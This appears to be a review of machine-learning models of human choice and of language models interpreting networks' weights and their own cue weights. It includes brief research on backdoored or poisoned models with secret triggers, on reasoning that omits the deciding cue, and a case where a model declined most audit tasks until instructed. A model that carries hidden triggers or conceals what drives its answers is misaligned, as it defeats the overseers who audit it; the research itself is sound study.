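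They therefore proposed that people use different strategies for different problems. Their "mixture of theories" has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities. One payoff curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. If one gamble dominates the other, the model does not use the curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble.

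| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

The mixture closes about three quarters of the gap between prospect theory and the network, and it needs less data than the network to predict well. But it is not fully readable, because two further networks use both gambles to set how much each curve is used. Peterson and colleagues found that the largest and smallest payoffs and the spread of payoffs were the best predictors of which payoff curve these networks would use. This is a useful summary of the mixing networks, but not an exact rule.

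Pooling many people's choices creates another difficulty, because a theory that fits the average may not describe any individual. Suppose the bank averages the scores of the strict officer, who requires both merits, and the generous one, who accepts either. Applicants with neither merit average 0, those with one average 2, and those with both average 4. The equation 2·x1 + 2·x2 fits these averages perfectly, so no network could predict them better. An analyst who followed the procedure would stop at this equation, although it is wrong about both officers. Peterson and colleagues did check their mixture against individuals. After they adjusted it to each participant, its average squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

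### Noise from online participants

A network also learns whatever is peculiar to the people who supplied the data. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the choices that Peterson and colleagues had collected online with choices from laboratory experiments. They trained networks on each set and tested them on both. (The laboratory data covered only 150 problems, so they first trained that network on simulated choices.)

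The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble, multiplied by 100.

| Network | New laboratory problems | New online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same, with noise added | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Each network did much worse on the other kind of data. The online participants' choices were closer to an even split, most obviously when one gamble dominated the other. In such problems, the share choosing the better gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

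Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing less carefully. They adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that some online participants guessed at random and the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory. The predictions fit best when 27.6% of participants guessed and the log-odds of everyone else's choices were multiplied by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted prediction is 86% for the less consistent choosers and 76% for all online participants. These adjustments removed more than half of the difference between the laboratory and online networks' errors on the online problems.

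This weakens the case for the mixture of theories' special treatment of dominated gambles, which may partly describe inattentive online participants rather than a strategy people use when choosing. The other parts could still be right, and noise did not explain all of the difference between the data sets.

Thomas and colleagues used existing theory to find the likely cause. The basic description of the gambles explained only 12% of the variation in how far the two networks' predictions differed. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%. They also tried SHAP, but its output did not lead straightforwardly to those features.

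Theory can also help a model predict in new settings. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combines machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people add the results of several kinds of mental simulation to a gamble's expected value. The combined model, BEAST-GB, predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not been fitted to, and its results helped the researchers improve BEAST.

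### Choices that depend on another player

In a game, the best choice depends on what somebody else does. Here is a simple case, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice:

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | You get 10, they get 20 | You get 30, they get 5 |
| You choose B | You get 15, they get 20 | You get 15, they get 10 |

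If you think the other player will choose at random, A is better, because it pays 20 on average and B pays 15. But the other player does better with C whatever you do. If you expect them to notice this, B is better, because it pays 15 against C and A pays 10. Game theorists call the first way of thinking level 1 and the second way level 2.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games of this size. Players faced a new opponent each time and did not learn the results until the end, so they had little chance to learn from experience. The readable models combined a level of thinking with aversion to risk and with noise:

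probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−η·[EU(A) − EU(B)]))

EU(A) is the expected utility of A, given what the player believes about the opponent. A low η means the player's choices are noisy, and at η = 0 the player is equally likely to choose either option. If A's expected utility is 5 units higher than the alternative's, a player with η = 0.2 chooses A 73% of the time and one with η = 0.02 only 52% of the time.

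Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, which is 0% for random predictions and 100% for a neural network trained on the same games. The Nash equilibrium, the standard theory of fully rational players, scored 22%. A model of level-1 players, with noise and risk aversion held constant across games, scored 82%.

To try to account for the remaining 18%, Zhu and colleagues let some settings vary from game to game. They kept the equations but used small networks to set the players' own noise, and the noise they expect from opponents, based on the payoffs. With level-2 players, this model scored 96%. Letting a network set the level of thinking as well raised the score only to 97%. So the theory had mostly failed to account for people choosing less consistently in some games than in others. People can understand this conclusion even though a network still sets the amount of noise.

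To describe which games were harder, they regressed the noise settings on features of the games and combined the useful features into an index of complexity. The index includes the number of reasoning steps needed, how awkward the trade-offs are, and how unequal the payoffs are. They then tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer over games that scored as more complex (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they come from new people and from measures the network had not learned to predict. The 96% figure is for the model that still contains networks, and the index is a simpler, less exact description of one part of that model.

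### Why a readable model can be harder to find

In these studies, researchers found a fully or partly readable theory that predicted choices almost as well as the network. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, explain why finding such a theory will not always be practical, even if one exists.

Their example resembles a loan officer who has a long list of yes-or-no cues, pays attention to only some of them, and accepts anyone who has at least a certain number of those. The readable model gives each cue a weight of 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't:

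accept if a1·z1 + a2·z2 + … + ad·zd ≥ b

Each z is 1 if the applicant has that merit, each weight a is 0 or 1, and b is the number of merits required. If the weights can be any numbers, a computer can quickly find some that fit the files perfectly, and with enough files they will also predict new applicants well. But those weights might be 0.37, 1.92 and −0.04, and the analyst cannot tell from them which cues the officer considers. Requiring every weight to be 0 or 1 makes the problem NP-hard, which means computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case and doubt that one exists. Trying every possible selection from 50 cues would mean checking about a thousand trillion selections.

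This result concerns the worst case. It does not apply to three cues, which give only eight selections to check, and real files may often be easier than the hardest ones. But it means that having a good predictive model does not guarantee that anyone can find an equally good readable one in a reasonable time.

### Naming what a network found in faces

A researcher can inspect the few numbers that describe a gamble or a game. But a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and knowing that a network gives weight to one of them doesn't help explain its predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method for data like this and tried it on decisions about whether to jail people awaiting trial.

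Ludwig and Mullainathan obtained records and mug shots for 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Judges had detained about 23% of the defendants. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Yet a network that used only the mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the researchers could predict with all their data. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention and the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

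The network was far from accurate, with an AUC of 0.625 where guessing scores 0.5, because much of what judges decide is hard to predict from any data. But it had detected something unfamiliar, since age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial qualities that psychologists usually study, such as trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in its predictions.

To find out what else it was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the inputs. Comparing two real faces would be confusing because they differ in so many ways. They used another network to generate artificial faces and alter each one gradually, raising or lowering the predicted chance of detention while keeping the face otherwise as similar as possible. The steps were then:

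1. Show people pairs of altered faces and ask which one has the higher predicted chance of detention, telling them each time whether they were right.
2. Ask them to describe the difference in words.
3. Ask different people to rate real mug shots for the quality that the first group named.
4. Check whether those ratings correlate with the network's predictions and with the judges' decisions.
5. Produce new pairs that do not differ in that quality, and repeat.

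In the first round, people began only slightly better than chance and improved to nearly 70% correct. Many of them independently described one face as tidier or better groomed. In the second round, with grooming held constant, they described one face as wider, rounder or heavier. Ludwig and Mullainathan called the two features "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced".

The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the heaviest-faced quarter than for the lightest-faced quarter. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and the familiar facial qualities. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

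The researchers did not name the features themselves because they might have seen what they expected to see, as people do with inkblots. Agreement among outsiders makes that bias less likely. The researchers also set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results were similar in those cases.

However, a correlation with the judges' decisions does not prove that grooming caused them. Judges also hear from lawyers, police and sometimes relatives, and the data did not include what these people said. A defendant who looks untidy may also differ in other ways that the judge notices. The features did not seem to be just signs of drug use, mental illness or poverty. In a further experiment, members of the public acted as judges and saw criminal records with randomly altered faces. They detained more of the people whose faces were less groomed or less heavy. Because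 the alterations were random, this result shows that the faces affected the participants' decisions, though court judges might behave differently.

The method also depends on people already having words for the pattern the network uses. If the network had used a pattern that nobody could describe, the participants might have learned to spot it without being able to name it.

### Centaur

The networks above each model one kind of choice. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a single model, Centaur, on data from 160 psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The records described each task in words and listed what the participant did.

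Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models, most of which psychologists had designed for one kind of task. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some kinds of task it had not been trained on. Binz and colleagues presented the ability to predict behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, not as the whole theory.

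Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a readable model. In the experiment they chose, people used ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others, to decide which of two products was better. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. People sometimes followed the most reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule that combined both considerations predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

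Critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices by representing the tasks as people understand them. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the records, or replaced them with an instruction to always give the same answer. Centaur's predictions were most accurate with the real instructions. But without them, it could still predict participants' answers better than the cognitive models could, and it did not reliably give the same answer when instructed to.

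A participant's earlier answers may explain some of this. If somebody repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time without any information about the options. A complete theory should include this habit, but a cognitive model that ignores it could predict choices less accurately than Centaur even if it correctly describes how people weigh the options.

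If Centaur's advantage over a theory comes from people's habits of answering, a researcher using it to look for the theory's mistakes will not find what the theory is missing by studying only the options. The researcher can check for this by also giving the readable model the participant's previous answers. If that model then predicts as well as Centaur, Centaur's advantage was no evidence that the theory was wrong about how people use the cues.

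## Can language models explain a network's judgments, or their own?

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a language model could tell what a trained network was for by reading its weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain text. It answered, with 99% confidence, that the network played the video game Breakout. Other researchers soon repeated the experiment and looked for its limits. They found that language models can describe small networks quite well, but do so more reliably by experimenting on a network than by reading its weights.

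### Naming the game

The four networks in the experiment had learned to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square has five inputs. Four record whether it holds the player, a moving object, a reward or an obstacle, and the fifth carries information from the previous moment. Willison (2026) quotes the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. It labelled these inputs but did not allow code or calculators.

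In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute showed the same networks three times each to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so they had not simply guessed from the prompt.

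The models seem to have relied mainly on the first layer, which connects 500 inputs to 32 hidden units and contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. If a square never contains an obstacle during training, its obstacle input is always 0, so backpropagation leaves the weights from that input close to their small starting values. The large weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared.

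A person can see this too. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned the first layer into a heat map with three lines of code. In Breakout the player shows up as a line along the bottom, and in Pac-Man the moving objects trace a maze. Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the four games from these maps, though one reader disagreed.

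Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a hole and hits the mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In a second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly but did not detect that the ship was firing. The third game confines the player to one row, where "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run out of three, Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, and concluded that they fired shots.

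Astra mostly missed the part that an analyst of judgments needs. Knowing that a loan network has large weights on income and debt tells the analyst little about what the network does with the two together.

Results were less impressive when the inputs had no spatial layout. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which do not form a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. Public lists of which byte stores which object's position may have helped it.

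*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared five models on a wider set of tasks. The models could analyse the weights numerically but could not freely run the networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 for reading networks and from 0.19 to 0.57 for repairing them.

### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

A language model can also fill gaps in its interpretation of a network with common answers. Kundu asked Claude which language each of three small text models had learned, and it said English in all 15 runs, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

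Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated what Claude read in a network's weights from what it assumed. One network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a famous collection with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude had no tools and no class names, but it noticed that the weights leading to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which were the vehicle classes, followed a different pattern from the rest. It also named the collection correctly.

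Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that these four belonged together, but it named them as if the outputs were in the usual order, so it mistook cars, ships and trucks for four-legged animals. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with over 99% accuracy for another animal classifier, and called the output for trees "frog".

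Judgment analysts normally label their cues, which prevents this mistake but makes another more likely. A language model given the labels "income" and "postcode" might use general knowledge to report what loan officers usually care about, instead of what the weights contain. A good test therefore needs cues for which general knowledge doesn't help.

### Networks that a language model wrote

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write networks from scratch, which were much easier to read than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues examined the one for Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of its 32 first-layer units. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

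Claude and Astra separately translated this network into ordinary code. They could do calculations on the weights, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. The programs also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

By contrast, nearly all the weights in a network trained on the same game are nonzero, and half have a magnitude below 0.08. Nothing in backpropagation requires each unit to have a single function, whereas Astra started with a plan and chose weights to carry it out. The loan officer's example network is also easy to follow because its weights express a rule that somebody already knew.

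This does not remove the need for training. The networks Astra wrote by hand to recognise handwritten digits were right only 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 97%. Breakout has a short strategy that a programmer could write down, but an analyst who could write down how a loan officer makes judgments would not need a network.

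### A rule missing from the weights

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, used a task closer to Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. Their networks classified requests for radiotherapy plans as suitable for automated planning or needing a physicist. A request needed a physicist if it broke any of four rules.

They planted most of the faults through the training cases. In some sets, every request that broke one rule also broke another, so a network could get all the cases right without learning the first rule. Claude Opus 5.5 then received the written rules and the network's weights, but no tools.

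It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks, including all 15 in which a rule was missing or a threshold had moved. It also repaired each of the 16, typically by changing three numbers. It did worse on healthy networks, clearing only two of five without being pressed for a final answer.

A much simpler method, which picks the rule whose own inputs have the smallest weights in the first layer, found the missing rules as well. It works when a network has never learned to use an input, because the weights on that input stay small. It would not work on the loan network, where the postcode has large weights that cancel each other out. Nusrat and Nusrat also chose the method knowing what kind of fault to look for.

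Testing the networks against the written rules caught every fault.

### Reading with and without a calculator

Willison complained that the original report mixed two abilities, reading weights unaided and analysing them with code. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two and also tested whether a language model needs to see the weights at all.

They invented 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. Ten inputs described ordinary clinical facts. The other ten were laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that Astra could not use its medical knowledge to guess their effects. In each group of patients, at most one relationship involved these values. It was either a threshold,

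0.9·max(0, l3 − 6)

or an interaction,

1.6·s(l5)·s(l8), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

Each l is a laboratory value between 0 and 10, and the formula's result is added to the log-odds of death. The curve s is close to 0 for low values and close to 1 for high ones, so the second formula raises the risk only if both values are high. The loan officer who requires both merits follows the same kind of rule.

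Astra had to explain each network and write a surrogate for it out of straight lines, bends and products. Liu and Yang then measured the relationship in both the network and the surrogate. They measured the interaction with the same contrast as in the loan officers' table, but with the values set at 2 and 8 instead of 0 and 1. The planted formula has a contrast of about 1.58. Astra's answer counted as correct if its surrogate's contrast had the same sign as the network's and was at least half as large.

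The table gives the number of successful runs out of three. The last column counts false alarms on networks with no planted relationship.

| Weights in network | What Astra had | Threshold found | Interaction found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Weights, no tools | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,217 | Weights, no tools | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3,457 | Weights, no tools | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3,457 | Calculator and weights | 3 | 3 | 0 |
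| 3,457 | Calculator and predictions only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 38,401 | Calculator and weights | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 38,401 | Calculator and predictions only | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without tools, Astra was reliable on the smallest networks, even when Liu and Yang halved the strength of the relationship. On networks of 3,457 weights, its answers varied widely between runs. In one run it missed the interaction completely, and in another it estimated the interaction at more than twice its actual strength. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger network was also deeper. With 20 inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 16 units has exactly 353 weights, but no network with only one hidden layer has exactly 3,457.

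Astra's replies help explain the failures. It wrote that it could not carry out all the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the gradients for one patient, aged 60 with average laboratory values, and extrapolated linearly to everyone else. The gradients were correct, but they applied only to patients similar to that one.

Liu and Yang rewrote two small networks by reordering the hidden units and flipping the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the predictions. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths, so it was not just matching patterns in the numbers.

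The calculator, which could run numerical calculations in Python, made the task much easier. One version held the network's weights, and the other only returned the network's predictions. Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and reported none in 21 runs on networks without one. A typical run took 13 minutes, compared with 23 to 62 minutes for runs on the larger networks without tools.

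Access to the weights made no measurable difference. In the runs with predictions only, Astra had to fit its surrogate to the network's predictions for patients it chose. Three other OpenAI models did about as well as Astra with the calculator and the weights. For networks of this size, then, the ability to compute and experiment mattered more than access to the weights. An outside auditor could examine a bank's network this way without the bank sharing its weights.

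Experiments can miss a fault that appears only in rare cases, and examining the weights might in principle reveal it. Nusrat and Nusrat planted a hidden trigger that sent certain requests to the wrong place only when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Someone testing round numbers would miss it. But Claude found this trigger from the weights in only one of three networks.

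Goworek and colleagues found something similar with small language models that had been "poisoned" to write gibberish after a secret keyword. Given a clean model and a poisoned one, Astra picked the poisoned one in all 10 runs when the poisoning had lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end. It never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoning did.

### An audit for unrecorded deaths

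Liu and Yang's second task was to find a group of patients for whom a network's predictions were wrong. They trained the network on records in which many deaths of women farmers over 65 were missing, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for these women were 1.6 too low, so a woman whose risk should have been 50% would get a prediction of about 17%.

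At first, when its only general instruction was to answer the user's request, Astra declined 17 of 21 audits and repairs. The usual reason given was that nobody can say whether a group's risk is too low without saying what to compare it with. That is correct, and attributions depend on a baseline for the same reason. Liu and Yang then instructed it to choose the most defensible comparison, state it and carry on, and it attempted all 24 tasks.

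With the calculator, Astra fitted an additive model to an invented, balanced population and compared the model with the network. Astra found the group in all six runs and placed the age limit almost exactly, whether or not it could see the weights. Without tools, it found the group in two of three runs but put the limit at 70.

Liu and Yang also wrote a script that tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no facts, with or without an age limit. It found women farmers over 70 in less than a second. That answer was about as good as those from the better two of the three other OpenAI models, but less precise than Astra's. However, Liu and Yang knew what sort of group they were looking for when they wrote the script, while Astra had to design its own search. Another script, which built a decision tree, missed the group.

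The audit also produced a false alarm. In one of its six runs with the calculator, Astra reported that a network trained on complete records overestimated risk by 0.53 for patients with a very low laboratory value. Liu and Yang counted anything above 0.5 as an error. The network did depart from the additive model there, so Astra described it correctly and was wrong only to treat the departure as a bias.

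Scripts did better than Astra at repairs. Liu and Yang asked for a network that raised the women's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and left everyone else's unchanged. A smooth network's output cannot jump when a patient turns 65, so without tools Astra raised everyone's log-odds by 0.8. This minimized the largest error but was useless as a repair. With the calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra raised the women's log-odds by about 1.5 but changed other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script achieved the same rise and changed the others' by 0.13 on average.

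### Faithful to the network, including its mistakes

Networks also learn accidental patterns in training, and Astra reported these too. Even for networks with no planted relationship, it listed three to eight unexpected effects in each run. The networks did have these effects, and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but the rule used to generate the patients did not include them.

Some of these accidents were systematic. Networks trained on the threshold rule learned interactions between l3 and other laboratory values, although the rule contained none. Liu and Yang trained three networks on different resamples of the same patients, and all three learned a negative interaction between l3 and l10, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85. Discarding findings that the networks did not share would therefore not have removed this interaction.

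Liu and Yang could recognise these accidents because they had written the rule themselves, but an analyst studying a real loan officer would not know the rule.

### Can a language model report its own cue weights?

A bank might replace the small network with a language model to judge the applications. The analyst can then ask the model how much each cue counts. People's answers to this question are often unreliable, so the analyst has to check the model's answers against its actual choices.

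Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini. Because they trained the models to use particular weights, they knew what the right answers should look like:

1. Invent 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two flats.
2. For each character, draw random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
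3. Train the model on 50 choices per character that follow these weights, without ever showing it the weights.
4. Have the model make 50 new choices per character, and fit a logistic regression to them to estimate the weights it uses.
5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and compare its answers with the estimates.

Step 4 is ordinary judgment analysis with a language model as the judge. The random weights matter because common sense can't predict them. Macbeth, for example, is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

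| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights taught and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and reports from the untrained original | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and the model's own reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models' reports therefore contained accurate information about their own choices that the original versions could not have predicted. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights used. The estimates from 50 choices contain some error, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

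For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation they found for people was about 0.80. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

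The results do not show how the models arrived at their reports, and Plunkett and colleagues leave the question open. A model might have accessed information about its own workings, or training it to choose in a certain way might also have trained it to describe itself as choosing that way.

Like people's stated weights, the reports could also be the same for a model that copied the strict loan officer and one that copied the generous one. All the taught preferences were weighted sums, so the experiment did not test whether a model can report an interaction.

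### Does written reasoning mention the deciding cue?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An analyst can test whether this reasoning explains a judgment by changing one cue. Suppose a language model gives an applicant a score of 4, then a score of 2 after the analyst changes only the postcode, to a worse one. If the reasoning for the second score discusses income and debt but never the postcode, it has left out the cue that lowered the score.

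According to Plunkett and colleagues, who cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the factors behind its answer. They add that this kind of study tests whether a model mentions a cue unprompted, while their own experiment tested whether it can report the cue when asked. A model might be able to report a cue when asked and still not mention it unprompted. And when the reasoning does mention the right cue, the model may have inferred it from common sense.

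Ahmed's study of image networks happens to include a small test of this kind, with Claude as the judge and the order of the outputs as the cue. In a session on a network with the usual order, Claude wrote that telling cats from dogs "relies on the standard CIFAR-10 order". The experiment with renumbered outputs supports this, because Claude gave the wrong names when the order changed.

Claude's explanation for the shuffled weights was less reliable. Claude wrote that it had guessed CIFAR-10 partly because the dataset is so common, but also that gaps between the colour channels pointed to colour photographs. Three of the network's 16 filters had a large gap before the shuffling and two had one afterwards, so the gaps were very weak evidence for this. These are single sessions, and they show only that the same explanation can include an honest admission and a poor reason.

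Outsiders often cannot examine a model's full reasoning. Kundu received only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and Nusrat and Nusrat could see only how long the reasoning was. With such limited access, an analyst can change a cue and compare the effect with the final explanation, but cannot check whether the reasoning mentioned a cue that the explanation omits.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to make a model's reasoning more honest by training on it directly, because this could teach the model to hide what influences it. They suggest training the model to report its weights accurately in answer to separate questions, then measuring whether its ordinary reasoning also becomes more faithful.
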